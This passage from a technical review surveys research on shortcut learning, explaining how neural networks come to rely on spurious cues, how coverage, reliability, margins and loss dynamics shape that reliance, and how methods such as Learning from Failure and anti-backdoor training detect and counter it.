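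The cue fails on about 100 of the training examples, and the model gets these right by memorising their random numbers. This has little effect on other examples, because a list of random numbers matches itself much better than it matches another list. Memorising one example raises its own margin by an amount proportional to 298, and typically changes any other example's margin by only about 17, the square root of 298, on the same scale. The memorised numbers don't help on new examples. On the test set, the model got about 90% right where the cue was right and about 30% right where the cue was wrong.

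Puli and colleagues proved that a max-margin model relies on the cue more than on the task feature if the cue is large enough and fails on fewer than a tenth of the examples, and the model also receives enough random inputs. This holds even when the model has fewer weights than there are training examples. But a linear model with fewer weights than examples must rely on the task feature alone if it has the same margin on every training example.

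This suggests penalising margins that are too large. Four such penalties were tested on real data, including a set of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups correlate with the label "toxic". On the comments, accuracy on the worst combination of label and group rose from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9%. On the bird photographs, it rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%. Each figure is an average over two training runs.

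Puli and colleagues dispute the original explanation of why spectral decoupling, one of the four penalties, works. The proof by Pezeshki and colleagues relies on an assumption that doesn't hold in Puli's linear example, yet the penalty still helps there. Puli and colleagues also argue that simplicity bias describes early training but doesn't explain why a network fails to learn the better feature later. It also can't explain their example, where the cue and the task feature are equally simple.

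### When training favours the cue, and when that does harm

Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, reduces the problem to two yes-or-no features of equal size. The task feature agrees with the label to the same degree everywhere. The cue's agreement varies between "families" of data, which could be reviews from different websites. Li measures agreement as a correlation, which is 1 if a feature is always right, 0 if it is right half the time and −1 if it is always wrong:

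P(feature is right) = (1 + correlation) / 2

The model is logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Li proved that if the task feature is imperfect, the trained model always gives the cue's answer when the cue's average correlation in training is higher than the task feature's. The same comparison between reliability and task accuracy determines the best attainable score.

What happens next depends on the test family. In Li's numerical example, the correlations in training are 0.55 for the task and 0.80 for the cue:

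| Data | Correlation of the cue | Error when following the cue | Error when following the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.80 | 10% | 22.5% |
| First test family | 0.70 | 15% | 22.5% |
| Second test family | −0.30 | 65% | 22.5% |

The shortcut works better than the task feature on the first test family, but the same model does worse than random guessing on the second. If the correlation between the cue and the label were between 0 and 0.55, following the cue would be better than guessing but worse than following the task feature. A developer who finds that a model relies on names therefore still needs to know how names relate to labels in deployment.

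Li's cue always has a value, so the theorem does not directly describe clean data. But the task feature keeps a positive weight in this model because it helps slightly whatever the cue's value. Without the cue, the model would use the task feature alone and be right 77.5% of the time. Complete failure on clean data requires another factor, such as the competing random inputs in Puli and colleagues' example.

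Li also proved that if the task feature is perfect and the cue is not, the model gives the cue some weight, but less than it gives the task feature, and makes no errors on any family. Puli and colleagues' model had a perfect task feature too, but it failed. The results are compatible because in Li's setup the cue is no larger than the task feature, and there are no random inputs that the model could use to memorise the cue's exceptions.

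### Contests between equally predictive cues

Experiments can also control for predictivity by making several cues perfectly reliable and observing which one the network uses. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) adapts the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a psychological test in which people work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number. In its version, WCST-ML, every training picture in a category has the same colour, shape, size and orientation. The test pictures combine these attributes in all possible ways, so the network's answer to a small blue triangle, for example, indicates which attribute it follows.

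On drawings of simple objects, three kinds of network all preferred colour. A plain feedforward network and a vision transformer used almost nothing else, while a ResNet also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. The preference was stable over ten random starting points. When the researchers stopped colour from predicting the category, the networks relied mainly on size.

Scimeca and colleagues then estimated how complex each cue is by finding the smallest ResNet that could learn to classify it with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000. The ResNet preferred the cues in the same order, with colour first. The researchers explain this by the fact that far more settings of a network's weights produce simple rules than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule.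 In support, they found that networks started at some distance from a colour-based solution still returned to one, while networks started near an orientation-based solution often moved to a colour-based one. The evidence is only suggestive because it covers four cues, and the second experiment ranked them slightly differently, with shape ahead of size.

On photographs of faces, the networks preferred ethnicity to gender and gender to age. This preference was weaker than the one for colour, and the three attributes together did not account for the networks' near-perfect scores on matched pictures. Scimeca and colleagues suspect there was another, unlabelled cue.

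In one experiment on text, researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to separate passages of Spanish code from English prose, and then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. It had learned to sort by language. They ran such tests for 663 pairs of 37 features, which ranged from emotional tone to a single planted word, and measured how strongly the model favored one feature over the other. From the results they calculated a "feature strength" for each feature. As with chess ratings, the difference between two strengths predicts the outcome. When they left a pair out of the calculation, the strengths still predicted which feature the model would favor 92.4% of the time.

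That figure is for fine-tuning, which adjusts all of the model's weights. For linear probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations, it was 96.5%. A feature's strength for a probe depended largely on how far the feature moved the average activations. Fine-tuned models were more sensitive to marks such as a word planted once in a passage than the size of that shift would suggest, which matters for names. Whole-passage features such as the language were among the strongest, and whether the passage contained a lie was among the weakest.

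The ranking isn't fixed. Telling a fine-tuned model in the prompt which feature to use usually moved it towards that feature, though the instruction barely affected probes. For some pairs, the feature the model learned also depended on which values were paired in training. When happy passages were confident and sad ones hedged, the model learned mood, but when the pairing was reversed, it learned confidence. An AI system carried out most of this work, and the researchers put the chance that the overall story is correct at about 80%.

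A weak cue can also do damage. NC State (2025) describes settings in which the spurious signal is too weak to detect easily in individual examples but still has catastrophic consequences. Models learned the correlation mainly from a handful of the examples that contained it. Ranking cues by strength could miss such cases.

### The kernel account

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, try to explain both why networks learn cues first and why the cues still dominate at the end. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, describes how much a training step on one example changes a network's output on another. It can be broken down into eigenfunctions, which are patterns of output that the network learns independently of each other. In a very wide network trained with squared-error loss, the fraction of the error in pattern i that remains after time t is

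e^(−η · λᵢ · t)

where η is the learning rate and λᵢ is the pattern's eigenvalue. If one eigenvalue is nine times another, the network still has 60% of the error in the slower pattern when only 1% remains in the faster one.

Lim and colleagues studied linear networks on data that form clusters, with most examples in clusters where the cue is right. They proved that the patterns belonging to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster. This alone would not matter if the slower patterns caught up eventually. But they also proved that larger clusters keep more influence after training has finished, provided that the examples within each cluster vary. When the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin, the influence of a cluster that holds a share π of the data is

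π / (average variance within clusters + π)

With a variance of 0.1, a cluster with 45% of the data has an influence of 0.82 and one with 5% has 0.33. With no variance, both have an influence of 1. Lim and colleagues note that Hermann and colleagues' proof assumes very small variance, which would hide this effect. Hermann and colleagues also change how large a feature is, whereas Lim and colleagues change how many examples support it.

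Lim and colleagues disagree more sharply with Puli and colleagues. Lim's group proved that as the penalty on large scores becomes very strong, a linear network approaches the solution for squared-error loss, which still gives the larger clusters more influence. They concluded that the preference for large margins is not the only cause of shortcut learning. Puli and colleagues' guarantee requires exactly equal margins, which are possible when one feature equals the label in every example. A linear model generally can't produce equal margins when the examples are scattered around the centres of their clusters. So a penalty on margins can help, as it did on the comments and the bird photographs, without removing the preference for the cue.

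These proofs about margins and clusters concern linear models, and the support for deep networks is experimental. Lim and colleagues measured how well different sets of labels line up with the largest eigenvalues in a pretrained ResNet-18. For photographs of birds and celebrities, labels based on the shortcut lined up better than the true labels. But they derived the shortcut labels from the trained network's predictions on the test set, so it isn't surprising that those labels were easy for the network to learn. Their test on digits with an added patch avoids this problem because they chose the cue in advance. As they enlarged the patch from one pixel to seven by seven pixels, the labels it indicated became easier to learn by the same measure.

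## How common and how reliable must a cue be?

A cue can change a model's answers even if it appears in only one of every hundred training examples, while one that appears in every example and is always right can have almost no effect. Both results come from experiments in which researchers inserted the cue themselves, so they knew how common and reliable it was and could vary one property at a time.

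### Coverage

How many training images need to contain a cue depends on the kind of failure. In an experiment described in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers trained small convolutional networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 images of dogs, ships and cars, after putting a coloured square in the lower right corner of some of the dog images. They varied the share of marked dogs across 17 values between 0% and 100%, and tested each network on ships with the square and dogs without it. As the share rose, the networks soon began to classify marked ships as dogs, but they kept recognising unmarked dogs until nearly all the training dogs had the square.

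The network misclassified marked ships even when few training dogs carried the square. No ship or car in the training data had the square, so it was a perfectly reliable cue for dogs at any coverage. The network still classified unmarked dogs correctly at higher coverage, because training on each unmarked dog helped it learn what dogs look like. A conflict test set can therefore reveal reliance on a cue at much lower coverage than a clean test set.

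Eshuijs and colleagues tested actors' names in film reviews at coverages as low as 1%, 0.3% and 0.1%, or about 240, 72 and 24 training reviews. At 0.1%, the size of the effect varied greatly between names. GPT-2 may have learned more about some actors than others in its earlier training, so the number of reviews alone doesn't determine whether a name becomes a shortcut. The researchers also tested names that were only 90% or 80% reliable, and even at 80% the names lowered the model's accuracy by four points.

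They then traced how the network processes a name. Each layer of GPT-2 has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a feedforward block, which transforms the information at each position. The name affected the output mainly through the first feedforward block and a few attention heads in the late layers. These heads push the model towards a label before it has processed the whole review, and switching them off weakens the shortcut. This may help explain why so few examples are enough, since the model can already recognise an actor's name and only has to learn which label goes with it.

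Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, tested much higher coverages. Singh fine-tuned two language models with about a billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts labelled positive or negative. One cue was a prefix, "Speaker 1:" for positive excerpts and "Speaker 2:" for negative ones. The other was capitalisation, with negative excerpts in capitals and positive ones in lower case. Singh measured the gap between accuracy on a matched test set and accuracy on the original excerpts. For capitalisation, with 2,000 training excerpts, it grew as follows:

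| Coverage | Unaltered training excerpts | Gap, Llama | Gap, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 14.4 points | 17.4 points |
| 95% | 100 | 17.8 points | 19.0 points |
| 99% | 20 | 51 points | 39 points |

Llama's accuracy on the original excerpts fell from 93.2% with no cue in training to 49.0% at 99% coverage, and Gemma's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. The speaker prefix, the closer of the two to an identity cue, did less damage, with a gap of 30 points for Llama and 15 for Gemma at 99% coverage.

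The steep rise between 95% and 99% fits the idea that a model needs enough examples without the cue. Another of Singh's experiments, which used 10,000 training excerpts, also fits this idea. At 99% coverage, 100 excerpts were unaltered, and Llama's accuracy on the original excerpts was 69.6%, compared with 49.0% for the smaller training set. But the share of unaltered excerpts matters as well as their number. Llama's gap was 17.8 points with 100 unaltered excerpts among 2,000, and 30.2 points with 100 among 10,000. Gemma hardly benefited from the larger set.

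Capitalisation and the prefix are not entirely comparable. The usual release of SST-2 is all in lower case, which was the cue for "positive" in this experiment. If the test excerpts kept that form, the cue was wrong for every negative one. A model that followed it would label everything positive and score about 50%, close to Llama's 49.0%. An excerpt without a speaker prefix, by contrast, has no cue for either label. So capitalisation may look more harmful partly because its cue is wrong for about half of the "clean" test set.

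### Cue information and task information inside the model

Singh also looked for a sign of the shortcut in the models' internal activations. At regular points during training, Singh fitted two linear probes to the average activations of each layer. One predicts the sentiment and the other predicts the cue. The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of activations, and the measure compares the two directions:

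CDRE = |cos(w_task, w_cue)|

The abbreviation stands for correlation-dependent representational entanglement. At a value of 0, the activations can contain the cue without shifting towards either sentiment. At higher values, changing the cue also moves the activations along the sentiment direction.

A probe can find a cue that the model encodes but does not rely on heavily. Probes identified the speaker prefix almost perfectly, yet in the experiments with 10,000 excerpts the final CDRE was below 0.01 for both models, and they still classified 86% and 88% of the original excerpts correctly. With capitalisation, the final CDRE was 0.28 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma, and accuracy was much lower.

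However, the measure does not separate harmful from harmless cues as cleanly as these figures suggest. In the smaller training runs, the speaker prefix had values around 0.1 in the deeper layers, about as high as those for a third cue, word overlap, which Singh treats as entangled with the task. When Singh penalised the alignment of the two directions during training, accuracy without the cue's help rose by exactly 10.0 points in both models for capitalisation and for word overlap, but did not improve for the prefix. Four identical gains are surprising, so the result needs replication.

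### Reliability

The third cue, word overlap, occurs naturally in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Models must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, and many shared words can hint that it does. Every pair has some overlap, so Singh varied the cue's reliability instead of its coverage. With a 99% reliable cue, Llama scored 95.8% when overlap agreed with the label and 81.1% on a balanced test set, where overlap gave no information about the label. Gemma scored 93.7% and 82.3%.

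A finer sweep comes from Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They laid one of ten faint textures over every CIFAR-10 picture, so coverage was always 100%, and varied how often the texture matched the picture's category. In one part of the study, they trained only a linear probe on fixed features. The features came from six pretrained networks and, for comparison, from the raw pixels. With ten categories, a texture that is right with probability p carries

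log₂ 10 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂((1 − p) / 9)

bits of information about the label. At p = 0.10 this is zero, since the texture is right no more often than chance. The accuracies are averages over the seven sets of features:

| Reliability | Information | Matched | Conflict | Cue-following rate | Texture removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0 bits | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% | 65.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 bits | 72.0% | 55.2% | 9.9% | 66.1% |
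| 0.50 | 0.7 bits | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 65.7% |
| 0.75 | 1.7 bits | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 62.7% |
| 1.00 | 3.3 bits | 100.0% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 35.6% |

Conflict accuracy falls by 12 points as reliability rises from 0.10 to 0.75, and by another 33.5 points from 0.75 to 1.00. The second drop is less abrupt when measured against information, because the texture provides nearly twice as much information at 1.00 as at 0.75. Raising reliability to 1.00 also removes the last training pictures with a misleading texture. A probe can only get those pictures right by using the object, so their presence probably explains why accuracy without the texture barely changes up to 0.75.

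None of this is visible in matched accuracy. At a reliability of 0.75, matched accuracy is 91.3%, higher than the texture alone (75%) or the object alone (about 63%) would give, so the probes combine the two. Combining them is a sensible use of the data, but it still reduces accuracy when the texture is wrong.

Reliance on the texture increased with its strength. With perfectly reliable textures, conflict accuracy fell from 28.2% at the faintest of four settings to 7.8% at the strongest. Part of this drop occurred because a heavy overlay also hides the object. Even when the texture carried no information, conflict accuracy fell from 70.4% to 52.0% over the same range. At all four strengths, higher reliability meant lower conflict accuracy.

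### Degraded pictures and later training

Park and colleagues tested whether lowering the quality of the training pictures would stop a model from picking up fine textures. They degraded the pictures but kept the texture perfectly reliable. The probes scored 5.6% on conflict pictures, compared with 11.4% without the degradation. They scored only 12.9% when the researchers removed the texture. The degradation had made the objects harder to recognise and left the texture just as predictive.

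Probes with nearly equal accuracy on matched pictures can differ widely on conflict pictures. After training with a reliability of 0.50, a probe on features from a vision transformer scored 89.4% on matched pictures and 72.5% on conflict pictures. After training on degraded pictures with perfectly reliable textures, the scores were 89.1% and 3.7%.

Park and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 from scratch in two stages. The textures had one of the reliabilities above in the first stage and strongly predicted the label in the second. After the first stage, networks trained with uninformative textures scored 30.5% on conflict pictures and followed the texture on 6.8% of them. After one pass through the second-stage data, they scored 4.7% and followed the texture on 82.7%. After 48 passes, every network followed the texture on every conflict picture, regardless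 of its first stage.

Early protection lasted longer in easier tasks. On handwritten digits with added textures, a small convolutional network first trained at a cue reliability of 0.25 still scored 63.3% on conflict digits after one pass through the cue-rich data, compared with 12.5% for one first trained at 0.75. But the CIFAR-10 result means that a carefully balanced first dataset may not protect a model that is later fine-tuned on data where the cue is informative.

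### How many sources share a label?

All the cues so far consist of one mark per label, but in real data many people or devices may produce examples with the same label. In a bachelor's thesis, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) studied a comparable situation by placing black silhouettes of handwritten digits on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each digit from 0 to 9 had N backgrounds that no other digit shared. Coverage and reliability were therefore always 100%, and only N changed, from 1 to 64.

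In the main test, Hidayat kept the same backgrounds but reassigned the sets to different digits. LeNet, a small convolutional network, gave these results:

| Backgrounds per digit | Accuracy after reassignment |
|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% |
| 8 | 71.3% |
| 32 and 64 | above 91% |

With only one or two backgrounds per digit, the network's answers almost always followed the background. The digits were clear enough to learn, since the same network scored about 94% when trained on digits without backgrounds. With 64 backgrounds per digit, the network has to learn 640 separate photographs to use the shortcut, and each appears with only a small fraction of the training digits, so learning the ten shapes is easier. By analogy, a model is more likely to rely on reviewers' names when two reviewers each write thousands of reviews with the same label than when hundreds write a few each, even if every name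 predicts the label perfectly.

The point at which the network switches from backgrounds to digits depends on the training method. The figures above are for squared-error loss. With cross-entropy loss, accuracy was 33 points lower at eight backgrounds, about 38%, but slightly higher at 64. The result at eight fits Puli and colleagues' account, in which cross-entropy keeps favouring larger margins after every answer is right.

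Averaging the predictions of eight separately trained networks raised accuracy from 71.3% to 88.4% at eight backgrounds per digit, but only from 37.5% to 42.1% at four. Averaging can cancel errors that differ between networks, but it does little when all of them have learned the same shortcut. At eight backgrounds, it also lowered the share of answers that matched the background from 26.9% to 16.3%. Only 11.6% of the averaged answers were wrong, so some of the matching answers must have been correct, and those don't show that the networks followed the background.

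### Network architecture

In Hidayat's experiments, larger networks kept relying on the backgrounds when there were more of them per digit. At eight backgrounds per digit, two Wide ResNets with about three and six times as many parameters as LeNet scored 13.0% and 26.6% after the reassignment. Hidayat suggests that a larger network can memorise a longer list of backgrounds. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the larger Wide ResNet did better than the smaller one. Hidayat also excluded runs that had not fitted the training correlation, which removed half of the smaller Wide ResNet's runs at 64 backgrounds, so comparisons there are less certain.

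Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, compared three types of network by adding a white 4×4-pixel patch to each training picture, at a position that depended on the picture's category. All the networks scored almost perfectly on pictures with matching patches. On clean pictures, convolutional networks lost the least accuracy, plain feedforward networks lost more, and vision transformers lost the most. In an earlier version with the same title, Suhail and Sethi (2025) found the same order on four standard datasets, and found that clean accuracy kept falling as training continued.

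The order may depend a good deal on the cue. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in a picture, which makes a patch's position harder to use than its appearance. A vision transformer usually receives an explicit code for each part's position in the picture. Suhail and colleagues suggest that this code may explain why transformers rely on the patch, and report that transformers without the code did nearly as well as convolutional networks. However, they write in their abstract that it was the transformers without the code that almost entirely ignored the image content, so the evidence is unclear.

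The order was reversed with textures, so neither type of network is generally safer. After training on Park and colleagues' digits with perfectly reliable textures, a small convolutional network scored 3.2% on conflict digits and a small attention-based network scored 48.0%.

The evidence on learning rates also conflicts. Suhail and colleagues found that larger learning rates increased reliance on the patch, while *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* reached the opposite conclusion.

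### Why there is no general threshold

Park and colleagues' results show that the safe level of reliability varies even for a single dataset and cue. At a reliability of 0.75, linear probes on fixed features followed the texture on 29.3% of conflict pictures, while networks trained from scratch followed it on 74.7%. Most of the fixed features came from networks that had already learned to recognise objects, so the probes could easily use the task signal. The networks trained from scratch had to learn to recognise objects from pictures in which the texture was also available as a cue.

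The difficulty of the task therefore matters as much as the quality of the cue. A token that is harmless in an easy task can dominate in a hard one, even if it is equally reliable in both. Grunenwald and colleagues added label noise to their book reviews because the text might otherwise have been so informative that the token hardly mattered.

A cue's properties are also not independent of each other. Lim and colleagues varied how well the shortcut label agreed with the true label in bird photographs, and found that a ResNet-18 without pretraining could learn the shortcut more easily as the agreement increased. Raising a cue's reliability therefore makes it both more useful and more available, so an experiment that appears to change one property can change two.

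*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) benchmarked methods for reducing shortcut learning. On handwritten digits, the methods brought no substantial improvement over ordinary training while the cue was up to 85% predictive. At 95%, most of them improved a standard measure of classification performance by about 5 to 10 points when the researchers reversed the correlation. A method can fail to help because the model doesn't rely on the cue or because the method doesn't remove that reliance, so these results don't show that cues up to 85% predictive are safe. The benchmark also covered other datasets, and its results varied with the kind of cue, the method and the strength of the correlation.

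## How do loss and confidence behave?

A reliable cue lets a model reach low loss and high confidence in training. When the cue stops predicting the label, the same confidence can make the loss several times higher than that of random guessing.

### The lowest loss a cue permits

Suppose every film review carries a name that points to the right label with probability r, and a model uses only the name. If it gives probability q to the label the name indicates, its average loss is

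loss = −r ln q − (1 − r) ln(1 − q)

The first term comes from reviews with a correct name and the second from reviews with a misleading one. The slope with respect to q is −r/q + (1 − r)/(1 − q), which is zero when q = r. The model therefore does best when it is exactly as confident as the name is reliable, and its lowest possible loss is

−r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

The table shows this minimum, along with the same model's loss on new reviews whose names are right only half the time and on a conflict test set.

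| Reliability in training | Lowest training loss | Loss with uninformative names | Loss on conflict reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.52 | 3.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 2.31 | 4.61 |
| 1.00 | 0 | no upper limit | no upper limit |

A model that gives each label a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on any of these data. When the names are uninformative, the model that predicts from them with 99% confidence is right equally often, but its misplaced confidence raises its loss to 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 4.61 = 2.31. When the names are perfectly reliable, training can always lower the loss a little more by moving q closer to 1, so how much the loss rises if the names later become uninformative depends on when training stops.

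A very low loss can be a warning sign if developers know how hard the task is. A model that gets 80% of reviews right from the text, and is equally unsure about all of them, cannot have a loss below 0.50. If the text fully determines the label for 60% of reviews and carries no information about the rest, the minimum is 0.4 × 0.69 = 0.28. A held-out loss of 0.06 is below both minimums, so the model must be using something other than the text.

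### Exceptions during training

That loss averages 0.06 but also varies widely between examples. When names are 99% reliable, 99 reviews in 100 have a loss of 0.01 each, and the remaining one has a loss of 4.61, about four fifths of the total.

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, tracked the loss separately for training pictures that agreed with a cue and for the exceptions. They coloured handwritten digits so that the colour usually matched the digit, and altered CIFAR-10 so that most pictures in a category had the same kind of image corruption. The loss on pictures that agreed with the cue quickly fell to almost zero. The loss on the exceptions rose at first, and began to fall only after the other loss was close to zero. The rise makes sense because every step that strengthens the network's reliance on colour also makes it more confident in the wrong answer on the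 exceptions.

This happened only when the cue was easier to learn than the task. When colour indicated the correct digit in 99% of training pictures, the network recognised 50.3% of digits in a test set where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% when it was trained without the correlation. When the network had to name the colour instead, with the digit as the misleading cue, accuracy was 99.97% and the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable.

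*Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) describes a similar asymmetry in X-rays whose data source correlated with the patient's health. A model trained to identify the source showed almost no sign of learning the health condition instead, so the source, an identity cue, was apparently easier to learn.

### Using early losses to find the exceptions

Learning from Failure is also the name of a training method that uses this difference. It trains two networks side by side and makes the first rely on the cue as much as possible. To do this, it multiplies the usual gradient for each example by a power of p, the probability the network gives to the correct label. With a power of 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient and one with p = 0.01 keeps 4%, so the first network learns mainly from examples it already finds easy. The second network trains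 with the ordinary loss, but each example has a weight:

weight = loss of first network / (loss of first network + loss of second network)

Suppose the second network has a loss of 0.5 on each of two examples. If the first network's loss is 0.01 on one and 4.6 on the other, the examples get weights of 0.02 and 0.90. The second network is therefore trained mainly on examples where the cue fails.

On the coloured digits, Nam and colleagues obtained these accuracies when colour and digit were unrelated in the test set:

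| Reliability of the colour in training | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.6% | 85.4% |
| 98% | 62.3% | 80.5% |
| 99% | 50.3% | 74.0% |
| 99.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% |

The method helps most when exceptions are rare, but its accuracy falls as they become rarer because there are fewer examples to learn the digits from.

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, explain why the groups separate so early. They proved that in a wide two-layer network with squared-error loss, the influence of a feature on the output initially grows in proportion to

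- for the cue: (size of the cue)² × (examples of the category with the cue − examples of the other category with it) / n
- for the task feature: (size of the feature)² × (examples of the category) / n

where n is the number of training examples. Suppose there are 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, and a name appears on 475 positive and 25 negative ones. The last factor is 0.45 for the name and 0.50 for the task feature. If the name is three times as large a feature, its influence grows about eight times as fast. The network's output for the 25 negative reviews with this name therefore moves towards "positive", away from its output for the other negative reviews.

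SPARE usually trains a network for only one or two passes through the data, then groups the examples in each category by the network's output. In the main training run, it draws examples from small groups more often. On the photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 62.6% to 91.6%. On a five-category version of the coloured digits, SPARE scored 83.0% on the worst combination, while Learning from Failure scored 0%, no better than ordinary training. Learning from Failure's gains evidently depend on the set-up.

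The loss is informative only for a limited time, because a large network eventually memorises the exceptions too. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) looked for a signal that remains after memorisation. After training a network on the bird photographs, Kumar blurred each training picture and checked whether the network's answer changed. The answer changed for about 70% of the exceptions, but for only 7.3% of ordinary landbirds and 3.5% of ordinary waterbirds. This fits the idea that memorised answers depend on fine details of individual pictures. Because exceptions were rare, 293 of the 462 flagged pictures were false alarms. The result comes from one run on one dataset.

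### Using early losses to find the cue

Defences against poisoned data use the same signal in the opposite way, treating low loss as a sign that a picture may contain the cue. In a typical attack, someone adds this cue, a small mark called a trigger, to some training pictures and gives them all the same label. The model then behaves normally until a picture contains the trigger.

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues poisoned a tenth of CIFAR-10 with nine kinds of attack. In all nine, the average loss fell faster on poisoned pictures than on clean ones, and in six the poisoned loss was almost zero after two passes through the data. Deleting low-loss pictures still does not work well, because some poisoned pictures keep a high loss and certain attacks need only 50 or 100 poisoned pictures to succeed. After about 20 passes, many clean pictures also have a low loss.

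The defence widens the gap in loss between poisoned and clean pictures. Whenever the loss on a picture falls below 0.5, training raises it again. Poisoned pictures tend to stay below this threshold anyway because their loss falls so quickly. After 20 passes through the data, the method sets aside the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss. For the remaining 80 passes, it lowers the loss on the other pictures and raises it on those set aside, which weakens the link between the trigger and its label.

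Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 97.7% of the time without the defence and 7.7% with it, while accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed. With 70% of the training data poisoned, two of the four attacks tested still succeeded more than 60% of the time. The researchers comment that nobody should train on such a dataset anyway, but people can only follow that advice if they know the data is poisoned.

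Models don't always learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a comparison of attacks and defences, found that under BadNets, one of the simplest attacks, the loss on poisoned examples was sometimes no lower than on clean ones.

### Data without exceptions

All these methods rely on a contrast between examples. If every review carries a perfectly reliable name, a model can lower the loss on all of them with the same rule, and the training curve looks like that of an easy task. The first network in Learning from Failure then has a low loss on every example, so no group stands out as one where the cue fails. The separation that Yang and colleagues proved requires two groups within a category, one that follows the cue and one that doesn't, but here every example follows it. A poisoning defence would set aside the 1% of examples that happened to be easiest and keep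 training on the rest, which carry the same cue.

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh encountered this limit when they compared remedies in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025). They left out two group-based methods when the shortcut correlated perfectly with the label. One of them, Just Train Twice, retrains a model with extra copies of the examples it got wrong.

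The loss signal is already weaker when names are perfectly reliable but some reviews have none. Guessing on a review without a name gives a loss of 0.69, which is much less conspicuous than the 4.6 from a confidently wrong answer, and an ambiguous review can legitimately have the same loss.

### Random label noise

Mislabelled examples also keep a high loss early in training. Networks first learn patterns that many examples share and memorise wrong labels later, as Bathula and Joshi (2026) describe in *Fisher Rank Inflation*. They measured the effective rank of the last layer's gradients, roughly the number of independent directions in which individual examples pull the weights. This rank rose while the network was memorising wrong labels and fell afterwards. It peaked at about 29 with clean labels and 97 when 60% of the labels were wrong. Presumably a reliable cue would not cause such a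 rise, since one rule fits all the examples, but they did not test this.

Several methods for noisy labels train mainly on low-loss examples, assuming that the others are mislabelled. If the data contain a cue, these methods could discard correctly labelled exceptions to the cue, which resemble wrong labels but would have helped the model learn the task.

Random label noise lowers a model's confidence, while a reliable cue raises it. Suppose 20% of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong and the inputs give no sign of which ones. The model minimises its training loss by giving the right answer a probability of 80%. It may still be right almost every time when tested against correct labels, which would make it underconfident by nearly 20 percentage points.

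Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured this effect in Laya, a model that reads a message and picks one of several options, such as the department that should handle it. They replaced some of the 2,818 training labels with random wrong ones and tested on 1,065 examples whose labels they left unchanged. The last column is mean confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points:

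| Wrong labels in training | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.9% | +6.6 |
| 10% | 86.7% | −4.6 |
| 20% | 83.5% | −12.3 |
| 40% | 78.1% | −24.3 |

With 40% noise, accuracy was 9 points lower than with clean labels, but mean confidence was about 40 points lower.

Khan and Misri also tried patterned noise, in which a label could change only to the option the model already tended to confuse with it. At 20% noise, accuracy fell to 79.4%, but the model was underconfident by only 7.2 points. The wrong labels were consistent with one another, so the model could learn them as a rule.

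The size of the underconfidence is uncertain because there was only one run at each noise level. Laya's training program also adjusts the model's confidence after training by dividing its scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. It chose the temperatures using part of the same corrupted training file, and Khan and Misri could not separate the effect of this adjustment from that of training on wrong labels.

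A name that always agrees with the recorded label would remove this uncertainty, even where the label is wrong. In the two-way example, the lowest possible loss would fall from 0.50 to 0, and the model could become as confident about wrong labels as about right ones.

### Confidence when the cue is wrong or missing

A model can be unsure when the cue is missing and still be very confident when it is wrong. For example, the two-weight classifier's confidence was 62% on clean examples and 98% on conflict examples.

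In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) measured confidence on real data where a correlation fails. They divided each of five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text into groups by label and cue. The group with the lowest accuracy had a disproportionate number of confident wrong answers.

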